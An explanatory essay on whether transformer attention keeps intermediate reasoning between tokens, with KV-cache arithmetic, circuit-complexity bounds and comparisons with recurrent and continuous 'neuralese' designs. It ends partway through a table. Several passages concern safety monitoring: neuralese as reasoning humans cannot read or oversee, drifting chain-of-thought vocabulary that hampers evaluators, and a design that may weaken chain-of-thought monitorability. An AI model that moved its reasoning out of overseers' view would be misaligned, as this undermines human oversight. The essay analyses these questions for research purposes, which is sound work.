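# How well transformer attention retains intermediate reasoning, compared with recurrent and continuous latent ("neuralese") reasoning

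## The question, and the parts of a language model it turns on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all the well-known ones, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text in small steps, and at each step it computes far more than the word it outputs. Researchers disagree about what happens to the rest of this computation. Some say it is lost, so the model has to rebuild its reasoning at every word. Others point out that attention, the central mechanism of a transformer, is designed to retrieve the results of earlier computation. The disagreement also matters for designing future models, because a model could in principle take its own internal vectors as input instead of writing its reasoning out in words. People often call this "neuralese" reasoning, and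 they disagree about how much it would add.

### How a transformer writes

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, which by convention has the input at the bottom and the output at the top. The most advanced models probably have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at a given token is a running total of what the layers below have computed there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

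A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on the one token alone. If $x_t^l$ is the vector at token $t$ as it enters layer $l$, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

$a = x_t^l + \text{Attention}(x_1^l, \dots, x_t^l)$

$x_t^{l+1} = a + \text{FeedForward}(a)$

The attention block computes three smaller vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query only with the keys of that token and earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current token's vector. In "Ann put the key in her coat", attention at "her" can retrieve what earlier layers computed at "Ann". The feed-forward block is a small network that expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again.

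A forward pass is one run through the model from the first layer to the last. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software adds that token to the text and uses it as the input to the next forward pass. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them for every layer in the key-value cache. The next pass computes only the new position and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

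A forward pass has a fixed serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Rauno Arike calculates this depth for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers. Arike counts three sequential operations in each layer's attention part and two in its feed-forward block, which makes 470 in all.

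### Chains of thought and recurrent networks

Some problems need more consecutive steps than one forward pass provides. A model can take more steps by writing its intermediate reasoning as tokens and reading them back, which is called a chain of thought. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, date the idea to about 2022, when researchers noticed that asking a model to think step by step raised its accuracy on maths problems from around 20% to over 80%. Developers later used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, and models began to produce effective chains of their own. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, list the Qwen3 series, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 among the models that work this way. Models usually write the chain on a scratchpad separate from the answer, partly because it can run to hundreds of pages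 that no user wants to read. Each token of the chain gives the same network one more forward pass and adds a position whose vectors attention can read later. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a LessWrong post, points out that the computation therefore grows wider as well as longer.

A recurrent network carries a state of fixed size from token to token and updates it at each one. The update is $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_{t-1}$ is the old state, $x_t$ is the new input, and $f$ is the same function at every step. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes recurrent networks from transformers by when they select which information to use. A recurrent network has to filter each token as it arrives, because it loses whatever the state does not hold. A transformer keeps its whole history and often delays the selection until the information is needed.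 In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, a transformer's cache at one layer is a pair of matrices with a row for every token so far, while a classical recurrent state is a single vector however long the text gets. Classical recurrent networks are also slower to train, because each step depends on the result of the one before, whereas a transformer in training can process all the tokens of a known text at once.

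### Two disputes that run together

Published descriptions conflict on whether the thinking a transformer does at one token survives to the next. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, writes that current transformers discard the residual stream between positions and reconstruct their reasoning context at each new one. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, compares a model without neuralese to a person with short-term memory loss who must constantly write thoughts down. According to its technical explanation, however, attention does let later forward passes access the internal vectors of earlier ones, but information can return from a late layer to an early one only through a token. The comparison with memory loss therefore overstates the technical claim, because the earlier thinking is still stored, although not all the layers that might use it can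 access it.

It is hard to settle this question by watching a model's behaviour. Mozer and colleagues report an exchange in which a user asks Gemini 3, in its fast mode, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to respond to guesses only with "higher" or "lower". The model answers "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three answers. The model may have failed to retain its number, or it may never have chosen one. It did not need one to answer consistently, because its earlier answers were all in the text. In another trial, Gemini 3's thinking mode chose 42 in its chain of thought, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, even though the number was there to read. Mozer and colleagues add that developers may have trained other models to avoid this particular failure.

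The other dispute is over how much a model could gain by passing vectors back to itself. Arguments for a large gain usually start by comparing how many bits a token and a vector can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries $\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6$ bits, about as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream, so *AI 2027* estimates that a vector might transmit over 1,000 times more. Zhu and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 2,700, based on 15 bits for a token and 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers.

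Both figures are capacities, so a vector with room for 40,000 bits may carry very few that improve the next step. *Reflections on Neuralese* makes the same comparison for the small model GPT-2 and warns against expecting the theoretical ratio in practice. The count also leaves out the key-value cache, through which an ordinary transformer already makes large vectors available to later tokens at every layer. Feedback would add a route from the late layers to the early ones, and a ratio of bits is a poor measure of how useful that route would be.

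### What people mean by "neuralese"

The word "neuralese" predates the current debate. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes earlier research in which one artificial agent had to tell another which of two bird pictures had a star on it. The agents communicated in vectors, and researchers tried to translate this "neuralese" into English by predicting the situation that had produced it.

Much of the current debate takes the term "neuralese" from *AI 2027*, where the full phrase, "neuralese recurrence and memory", covers two inventions. Recurrence feeds the residual stream back into the early layers, giving the model a chain of thought made of vectors. Memory stores the system's long-term notes as bundles of vectors too, some temporary and others shared by all the agents that a person or company uses. The name reflects an expectation that humans would find such vectors hard to interpret.

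Arike's definition leaves out the memory banks but is stricter about recurrence. He defines neuralese as "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence", where opaque means that nothing along the chain passes through a form people can understand, and the chain must be much longer than a single forward pass of today's models. A model that fed a vector back once or twice between written words would not be reasoning in neuralese. He follows *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on LessWrong written because safety researchers kept talking past one another. Some had endless loops of vectors in mind, and others an alien language made of tokens.

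The press uses "neuralese" more loosely. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains it as AIs reasoning "in their heads", in a form humans cannot reliably understand or monitor. Taken literally, this covers every transformer, since each forward pass involves computation that is never written out as text. The difference became a public issue in September 2026, when reports of a looped design in OpenAI's Astra alarmed safety researchers (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*).

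"Latent reasoning" is the better name for the broad category of multi-step reasoning that a model does in internal vectors without writing it out. Neuralese is the kind that runs in long chains, with vectors going back into the model and no readable token in between. A transformer that works out two facts in a single pass and combines them is reasoning latently, but calling that neuralese is not very useful.

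A written chain of thought that has become hard to read is different from neuralese. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that the reasoning of OpenAI's models used words such as "illusions", "marinade" and "overshadow" far too often, with shifting meanings that were hard to determine. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* classifies this as linguistic drift and asks readers to stop calling it neuralese, and Arike also excludes it. "Marinade" is still one token that returns to the first layer with about 17 bits, like any other, and a person can at least record it and study how the model uses it. Drift and neuralese may be equally bad for someone trying to monitor a model, and *AI 2027* mentions artificial languages as a substitute that would serve its story about as well. But they differ greatly in what they let the network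 compute, because drift opens no new path between the layers.

### Across tokens and within a token

"Recurrence" is also ambiguous. On a grid with a text's tokens along the horizontal axis and the model's layers up the vertical axis, it can run in either direction. Recurrence across token positions carries information from one token to the next, as the state of a recurrent network does. Recurrence in depth stays in one column, where the model sends a token's vector through the same block of layers several times before it outputs anything. Zhu and colleagues call these horizontal and vertical recurrence, and Mozer and colleagues call them recurrence in step and in depth.

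Mozer and colleagues warn that researchers easily confuse the varieties of recurrence. They class looped transformers as recurrent in depth alone, and Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network, as recurrent in step alone. Some designs combine the two. In Coconut, a continuous chain of thought from researchers at Meta, the final layer's hidden vector at one position becomes the input to the first layer at the next. In Zhu and colleagues' notation, a written chain computes $y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t))$, where $S_t$ is the stored context and decoding yields a token. A latent chain differs only in omitting the decoding, and computes $z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$.

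The direction determines how long a model can go on without writing anything readable. Suppose a transformer has 100 layers. If it loops through all of them twice, each token gets 200 layers of computation, and the next token starts again from the first layer. If it instead runs ten steps of a continuous chain, the tenth step builds on 1,000 layers of computation with no readable word in between, and an eleventh step would add 100 more. A looped model can also reach 1,000 layers by looping ten times, but that is then the limit for each token, however many tokens follow.

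The five designs below differ in what they pass on and where it arrives. When generating text, they all also read back each word of the answer so far.

| Design | What it passes on | From which layer to which |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Keys and values for every token so far | Each layer to the same layer at later tokens |
| Transformer with written chain of thought | Keys and values, plus tokens that hold intermediate results | As in the plain transformer; also last layer to first layer at the next token, through the written token |
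| Recurrent network | A state of fixed size | Each layer to the same layer at the next token |
| Continuous chain of thought | Keys and values, plus the last hidden vector | As in the plain transformer; also last layer directly to first layer at the next position |
| Looped transformer | Keys and values, plus the residual stream from one round to the next | As in the plain transformer; also top of the looped block to its bottom, at the same token |

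## What attention keeps from earlier tokens

Inside a plain transformer, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones only through the keys and values that the attention blocks compute. Whether earlier reasoning is retained depends on what these vectors contain and which layers can read them at later tokens, both of which follow from the attention formula.

### The access rule

At token $t$, the attention block in layer $l$ multiplies the residual stream $x_t^l$ by three matrices of learned weights to get the query, the key and the value:

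$q_t^l = W_Q^l x_t^l, \qquad k_t^l = W_K^l x_t^l, \qquad v_t^l = W_V^l x_t^l$

The weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, for every $s$ up to and including $t$, is

$w_{t,s}^l = \dfrac{\exp(q_t^l \cdot k_s^l / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^l \cdot k_r^l / \sqrt{d})}$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The block's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix:

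$\text{Attention}_t^l = W_O^l \sum_{s=1}^{t} w_{t,s}^l \, v_s^l$

Real models run several of these computations in parallel in each layer, each called a head. Most also rescale the vectors first and rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. None of this changes which vectors the block can attend to.

An earlier token's key and value in layer $n+1$ depend only on $x_s^{n+1}$, the vector that entered that layer. Because each layer adds its result to the stream, this vector is a sum:

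$x_s^{n+1} = x_s^1 + \sum_{m=1}^{n} (A_s^m + F_s^m)$

where $A_s^m$ and $F_s^m$ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $m$ added at token $s$. So layer $n+1$ at a new token can read what layers 1 to $n$ produced at every earlier token. It cannot read what layer $n+1$ itself produced there, because the keys and values come from the vector that enters the layer, before the layer has done any work.

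Suppose layer 10 of a 28-layer model works out, at the word "bank", that the text means a river bank. At every later token, layer 11 can read that result, and so can the layers above it, unless a layer in between has cancelled it out of the running total. Layers 1 to 10 cannot read it at any of those tokens.

Later tokens may not be able to read everything in an earlier token's residual stream, because the stored keys and values can be narrower than the stream. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the residual stream has 1,536 numbers, but each layer stores a key of only 256 numbers and a value of the same size (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*). Learned matrices select which part of the stream later tokens get. Some models also restrict how far back attention reaches. In Google's Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so only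 the other five can attend directly to the start of a long text.

### Two descriptions of the same flow

The blogger nostalgebraist describes the access rule in programming terms in *information flow in transformers*. The model is a function that runs once for each token. Its memory is a row of blocks, roughly one per layer, and each block has a cell for every token. The function must visit each block once, in order, writing to its own token's cell and then reading that cell and those of all earlier tokens. It can therefore read a block at only one point in its run, whereas an ordinary program can read a saved value at any later line.

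The result is a trade-off between how much processing the data has had and how much the function can still do with it. Data in the early blocks has had little processing. When the model processes "Fido is a", for example, the first block holds a representation of "Fido" that doesn't reflect the other words. By the late blocks, the data has been heavily processed, but the function must soon output a word. nostalgebraist explains the restriction by training speed. At each block, the computation for a token uses only what the other tokens have just written there, so the model can process tokens in parallel during training and get exactly the same result as processing them one at a time.

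The pseudonymous writer janus puts more weight on what the design allows. According to the summary by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues in *Latent Introspection* (2026), janus describes two highways. The residual stream carries information up through the layers at one token, and the keys and values carry it across tokens at one layer. Information can go up and across in any order, so between one point and another that lies $m$ tokens later and $n$ layers higher there are

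$\binom{m+n}{n}$

routes. The formula is correct, because at each of the $n+1$ layers along the way the information can make one jump forward of any length, including zero, and the jumps must add up to $m$. For ten tokens and ten layers there are already 184,756 routes.

However, the number of routes is a poor guide to how much information gets through, because they all pass through the same fixed-width vectors and many probably carry copies of the same information. More routes also don't give the model more consecutive steps, because no route leads from a higher layer back to a lower one. The number of routes does support janus's main conclusion that language models can in principle access their earlier internal states.

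### The exchange under Lunt's predictions

Many people still believe that a transformer loses its intermediate reasoning after each token. Taylor Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that language models will plateau, partly because he believes the whole model runs again for every token with its working memory "completely wiped". He compares it to a person who must stop every ten seconds, write down one word, and then forget everything about the problem except the words written so far. He thinks neuralese would help but would still lose information unless the memory were about as large as the model's entire intermediate state.

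Commenters replied that attention gives the new token access to earlier results. Lunt said he knew this and gave a more specific example. Suppose the feed-forward block in layer $n$ computes that a passage is definitely hostile and possibly political. Its output has limited room, so it passes on only the hostility. If the next token is "Trump", layer $n$ has to compute from scratch that the text is political, even though it had identified this as a possibility one token earlier. He suggested that in a different architecture, something like a brain area for politics would already be slightly active.

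One commenter answered that everything layer $n$ outputs is available to layer $n+1$ at later tokens. Lunt replied that layer $n$ would still repeat work it had already done at earlier tokens, and that layers $n$ and $n+1$ would both need to be able to detect politics. He added that the network would have to get deeper as the text got longer, because the judgement made at each token would be available to the next token only one layer later.

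The commenters are right that if layer $n$ writes "seems political" into the residual stream, layer $n+1$ can read that judgement at the next token and every token after it. The person in the analogy, by contrast, cannot look up what they were thinking nine words ago. A commenter also pointed out that a recurrent network is worse off than a transformer here, because it can overwrite important information in its state and lose it permanently.

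Lunt is right that layer $n$ cannot use its own results from earlier tokens. If its computation at "Trump" depends on whether the text is political, it has to recompute this or get it from a lower layer, so the model uses weights and computation on the same thing twice. The exchange did not establish how much this hurts a trained model.

His claim about growing depth is true only of some tasks. In one step, layer $n+1$ can read and combine results that layer $n$ computed at fifty earlier tokens, so a longer text does not in itself require more layers. But when each result depends on the one before, as in a running tally, each must be computed in a later layer than the last, and a long enough chain needs more layers than the model has.

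Later tokens cannot read the expanded vector inside a feed-forward block, because only the block's output is added to the residual stream. In GPT-3, the expanded vector has 49,152 numbers and the stream has 12,288. The next layer at the same token cannot read the expanded vector either, so this loss isn't caused by moving from one token to the next. A neuralese model that fed its residual stream back to the first layer would lose the same activations.

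The loss is also smaller than Lunt suggested. He imagined an output a thousand times narrower than the widest part of the block, but in GPT-3 it is only four times narrower. The 49,152 inner numbers are a fixed function of the 12,288 that entered the block, so they contain no information that was not already in the input. The model keeps that input and loses some of the results computed from it, a few operations' worth at a time. A commenter noted that the block is only a layer or two deep, so the model can repeat its computation if that is useful. To do so, a later layer would need to have learned similar weights, which is the duplication Lunt was complaining about.

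A transformer also discards its queries and attention weights. Later tokens can't attend to what the last layer adds, because there is no layer above it to read that output.

### Why it does not matter that the cache is an optimisation

Lunt also described the key-value cache as "just an optimization", and he is right about that. The software could delete the cache after every token and run the whole text through the model again. But this does not support his argument. Later words never change the vectors of earlier tokens, so running the text again produces the same vectors at the same layers, and the new token reads them as it would have read the stored ones. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, make the same point: storing and recomputing are identical from the model's point of view. (In practice, rounding can differ slightly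 between runs on some hardware.)

Qasim and colleagues tested this on six open models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They ran a text through each model and recorded each layer's cached keys and values, along with the residual vector that entered the layer. Then they recomputed the keys and values from the residual vectors. In every layer with ordinary attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones exactly. In Gemma's 29 sliding-window layers, the values matched but the keys did not, because those layers rotate keys by their position in the window and the reconstruction used their position in the text. The researchers also had each model generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it. The outputs were identical, but generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

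The result is unsurprising, since the reconstruction applies the same weights to the same vectors in the same order. It confirms that the software does what the attention formula requires. Qasim and colleagues also propose storing one residual vector per token in place of the cache, which on Gemma 3-4B would take 5 KB instead of 136 KB. Their claim that this one vector can serve every layer is more doubtful. The reconstruction test does not establish it, because the test built each layer's keys and values from the vector that entered that same layer. To get the keys of layer 20 from vectors that entered layer 5, a computer has to run layers 5 to 19 again, because those keys depend on the results of the earlier layers. Storing the residual vector at all 34 layers would avoid the rerun, but it would take 170 KB, more than the cache itself.

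It is tempting to conclude that a transformer has no state of its own, because its cache is a function of the text, and that a recurrent network does have one. But a recurrent state is a function of the text too. Writing out the update $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ in full gives

$s_t = f(f(\dots f(f(s_0, x_1), x_2) \dots, x_{t-1}), x_t)$

and anyone with the inputs and the weights can recompute it. What differs is how many consecutive steps this takes. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a classical recurrent network needs 10,000 updates one after another. A transformer with 28 layers can rebuild its whole cache in one parallel pass of 28 rounds, each of which handles all 10,000 tokens at once. A recurrent state can therefore be the product of a much longer chain of steps. That is an advantage in depth, and it does not mean that the transformer has forgotten its earlier work.

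### An experiment that separates the cache from the text

When a model recalls something, it is hard to tell whether it retrieved a stored result or worked the answer out again from the text, because the cache and the text normally go together. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed the cache without changing the text. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and nine concepts, including cats, death and programming. For each concept, they computed a "steering vector" by comparing the model's internal vectors on prompts that asked it to talk about the concept with those on neutral prompts. They added one of these vectors at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then switched it off. The cached keys and values from that exchange now carried a trace of the concept. In a second message, the researchers asked whether the model detected an injected thought,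 and they measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

On its own, the injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the prompt a summary of janus's account of information flow and of an earlier study of introspection in language models. With this summary, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Answers to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the injection had not simply made the model more inclined to say yes. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong moved by up to 25.8 points.

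A second task gives better evidence that specific content survived. The researchers showed the model the nine concepts as a numbered list in shuffled order and asked which one they had injected. They read its answer from layer 62, near the top, because the signal weakened in the last few layers. In the best condition, the answer carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. It was correct 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread.

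The words were the same whichever concept the researchers had chosen, so the later tokens must have got this information from the cache. Signs of detection appeared from about layer 48 upwards, above the layers where the researchers injected the concept, which fits the access rule. vgel and colleagues conclude that the cache works as a persistent hidden state for the length of a conversation, and the experiment supports this conclusion.

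The experiment is much weaker evidence about how well models use this state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a strong artificial signal, and the wording of the prompt made a large difference. The document that helped the Qwen model reduced the larger Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The researchers also accept that the concept readout may show only that the injected vector persisted, not that the model was monitoring itself. Persistence is still enough to show that attention retains the signal.

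### How much the cache stores

The size of the cache for one token is easy to calculate:

bits per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bits per number

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and stores each number in 16 bits. It stores both a key and a value for each token, so a token's cache entry takes 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 917,504 bits, or 112 KB. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so the cache entry is more than 50,000 times larger.

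The dimensions that Qasim and colleagues report allow the same calculation for other models, here with 16 bits per number throughout.

| Model | Layers | Key-value heads | Head size | Cache per token (bits) | One residual vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 30 | 3 | 64 | 184,320 | 9,216 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 2 | 64 | 98,304 | 14,336 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 8 | 128 | 917,504 | 16,384 |
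| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 2 | 128 | 229,376 | 24,576 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 34 | 4 | 256 | 1,114,112 | 40,960 |

The residual vector in Gemma 3-4B holds 40,960 bits, and the model already stores 27 times that many for later tokens to read at every token it processes. The usual bandwidth argument for neuralese leaves out this storage. Zhu and colleagues' ratio of about 2,700, for example, compares a token only with a 40,960-bit vector.

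The cache's capacity also overstates how much information it holds. At the first token of a text, the stored vectors depend only on that token, so they can take only about 150,000 different values, and the 917,504 bits of storage hold at most 17 bits of information. By the hundredth token, the limit is about 1,700 bits. Measured in bits, the cache never contains more information than the text. It is useful because the model has already worked out some of the text's implications, which a count of bits does not measure.

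Cache size also depends on design choices that have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B but stores a quarter as much per token, because it has fewer key-value heads. This difference is not good evidence that it retains only a quarter as much of its reasoning.

A transformer stores more information about earlier tokens than it can read in one forward pass. In Qwen3-0.6B, the cache for ten thousand tokens takes up about 1.1 GB. Each attention block adds one vector of 1,024 numbers to the new token's residual stream, regardless of the text's length. Each vector blends values from many tokens, and one forward pass adds at most 28 of these vectors, or 56 KB.

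Still, models are sensitive to changes in the cache, even in parts that look negligible. Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections of two small models from 64 dimensions to 32. By a standard measure, the remaining dimensions captured over 95% of the strength of the matrix that determines the attention scores, yet the output matched the original at only 5–15% of tokens. They also tried five methods of deleting entries from the cache. Even when these methods kept 384 of 512 tokens, the output matched at only 6–28% of tokens. Token matching is a harsh measure, because one changed word early on can alter everything after it. Deleting an entry also removes the model's access to both the word and anything it had worked out there, so the deletion tests don't show how much of the damage comes from lost reasoning and how much from lost text.

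## Why late results cannot return to early layers

When attention passes a result to a later position in the text, it also moves the result up at least one layer. This matters little for a single result, but a chain of results in which each depends on the one before uses at least one layer per link.

### Every path goes up

Write $(t, l)$ for the result that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream at token $t$. A result $(t', l')$ in another layer can depend on it only if $t' \ge t$ and $l' > l$. Now take a chain of $m$ such results, each of which depends on the one before:

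$(t_1, l_1) \to (t_2, l_2) \to \dots \to (t_m, l_m)$

The layer number rises at every arrow, so in a model with $L$ layers the chain can contain at most $L$ results, however long the text is. A 28-layer model that has read 10,000 tokens can use far more results than one that has read ten, but neither can build a chain of more than 28 results before it outputs a token.

Suppose a two-layer model has to track a ball hidden under one of three cups. If each instruction is a single token and each layer can do one update, the model runs out of layers after two updates.

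| | Token 1: "ball under cup 1" | Token 2: "swap cups 1 and 2" | Token 3: "swap cups 2 and 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | Nothing left to do | Reads "cup 1" from token 1 and works out "cup 2" | Needs "cup 2" but cannot read it |
| Layer 1 | Works out "cup 1" | Cannot read layer 1's result from token 1 | Cannot read it either |

At token 3, the model needs the answer that layer 2 produced at token 2. Only a third layer could read that answer, and the model has two. If the model had written "cup 2" as text, layer 1 could have used it in the next pass.

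Mozer and colleagues describe this as a state that moves deeper into the stack with each new input until it comes out at the top. They argue that this causes trouble well before the state reaches the top, because few layers remain to use a result that arrives late. In their example, Fred takes the day off, picks up his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised him on footwear for a river bank, then said he was highly likely to find an ATM there. They connect this inconsistency with an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on another Google model, Gemma2-9B. The model's shallow layers held a mixture of the two meanings of "bank", and only deeper layers settled on the river.

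The experiment fits the access rule, but the conversation is weaker evidence for it. Gemini had already written "river bank" in its first answer, so that decision was available to its early layers as text. Mozer and colleagues also note that newer models make this error much less often.

The rule that information never moves down to earlier layers holds only if each layer reads keys and values computed at its own level. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out an exception in a memory-saving scheme for Huginn, an experimental looped transformer. If the model runs its block for ten rounds but has cache slots for only five, round 6 overwrites what round 1 stored. At the next token, round 1 reads a result from round 6, so information moves back down and the possible chain of sequential computation grows with every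 token.

### The bound on what one pass can compute

Complexity theory helps describe what a fixed number of layers can do. A circuit is a network of simple gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with depth that stays constant and size that grows at most polynomially as the input grows. It includes addition, multiplication and sorting, which a computer can do in a few highly parallel steps.

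Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer cannot go beyond this class in one pass. Take a transformer with $d$ layers that reads $n$ tokens and stores each internal value in at most $c \log n$ bits, for some constant $c$. A family of threshold circuits can reproduce its output with depth

$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$

where $d_\oplus$ is the constant depth that such circuits need to add up $n$ numbers approximately. The input length $n$ does not appear in the formula.

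The proof builds the circuit one layer at a time. A number with $c \log n$ bits has only about $n^c$ possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size and depth 3 can compute any function of it. Each layer needs three such tables: one to compare queries with keys, one to multiply values by their weights, and one for the feed-forward block. It also needs two large sums, one over the attention scores and one over the weighted values, each of depth $d_\oplus$. The depth per layer is therefore $9 + 2d_\oplus$. Converting the input tokens into vectors accounts for the remaining 3.

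The theorem makes three assumptions. The number of layers must stay fixed as the text gets longer. Precision may grow only with the logarithm of the length, which is a looser limit than real models need, since they use a fixed 16 or 32 bits and $\log_2$ of a million is about 20. The model must not read its own earlier output, so the bound covers one forward pass but not a written chain of thought.

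Precision matters because earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision to show that transformers can compute anything a computer can. However, *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far higher than anyone could use in practice.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers have this limit because they run in parallel, which makes training fast. They speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel would have a similar limit. They also say the limit might help models learn, but they have no evidence that it does.

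### Five shuffled objects

Suppose five objects start in a row, ABCDE, and each input token is an instruction to rearrange them. The task is to find their order after $n$ instructions. A person solves this by updating the row after each instruction, and only 120 orders are possible.

The order of the instructions matters. If the first two objects in the row ABCDE swap places and the last one then moves to the front, the row becomes EBACD. If the last object moves first, the row becomes AEBCD. Counting how many times each instruction occurred is therefore not enough to determine the final row. Counting is enough for a light switch, because a light that starts off is on after any odd number of flips. Order also matters with three or four objects, but those rearrangements break down into simpler stages that a circuit can handle by counting, while rearrangements of five objects do not.

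David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could compose these permutations for inputs of any length, the two classes would be the same.

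Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that transformers cannot track five objects in one pass depends on this conjecture. If it is true, every transformer that meets the theorem's assumptions must fail on some sufficiently long list of instructions. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* proposes using transformers to test such conjectures. If a transformer learned a problem of this kind and generalised perfectly to harder cases than it had trained on, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

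Other impossibility results rest on a weaker assumption, that TC0 does not contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, under this assumption, one pass cannot always tell whether a set of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses) contains a contradiction, or whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string. It would be much more surprising if this assumption were false than if TC0 were equal to NC1.

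### What blank tokens add

A model could also get more computation by processing extra tokens with no content, called padding or filler tokens. Each one gives the network another column of vectors to compute. But late results still don't return to the early layers, because the filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0 when the number of blanks may grow as any polynomial in the input length. The result uses the version of TC0 in which a simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths. Researchers already knew that padded transformers could solve only problems in TC0, but not whether they could solve all of them.

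In the proof, the blanks serve as storage space. To check whether any token occurs twice in a text of 100 tokens, the construction assigns one blank to each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of positions. All the blanks check their pairs at the same time, and the next layer combines the answers. A question about three positions at once needs a million blanks. Nested questions, such as whether for every position there is another with some property, need more layers, however many blanks are added.

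The proof uses an idealised form of attention that divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. The later paper *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that most such assumptions do not affect the result, but numerical precision and depth affect it greatly. If precision stays constant as the text grows, padded transformers can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits cannot determine which of two symbols is more common in a long input.

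So in theory, padding makes the computation wider but no deeper. It may still help a real model, because real models can do far less than TC0 allows. Experiments with filler tokens have tested whether it does.

### How far a fixed depth reaches

The two-layer model failed because it updated the ball's location one swap at a time. Instead, layer 1 could have read both swaps at token 3 and combined them into a single rearrangement. Layer 2 could then have applied that rearrangement to the ball's starting place, which layer 1 had computed at token 1.

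The same method works for longer lists. With eight permutations, the first round combines neighbouring pairs and leaves four, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one. Doubling the length of the list adds one round, so a list of $n$ permutations takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, the logarithm rounded up.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), this idea becomes a theorem about regular languages. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading from left to right, and tracking five objects is one example. For any regular language, a transformer with

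$4 \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$

layers can recognise strings of length $n$. If the model has to reuse the same weights in every round, each round takes eight layers, not four.

A similar proof covers graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. The model first records which points are directly linked. In each round, it then looks for a midpoint that joins two shorter paths. For example, if there is a path of up to four steps from A to K and another from K to B, there is a path of up to eight steps from A to B. The maximum path length the model can check doubles every round, and a graph with $n$ points takes $2 \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers.

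The formulas also give the largest input that a model with a fixed number of layers can handle by these methods.

| Layers | Permutations or other regular language: longest input | Graph connectivity: most points |
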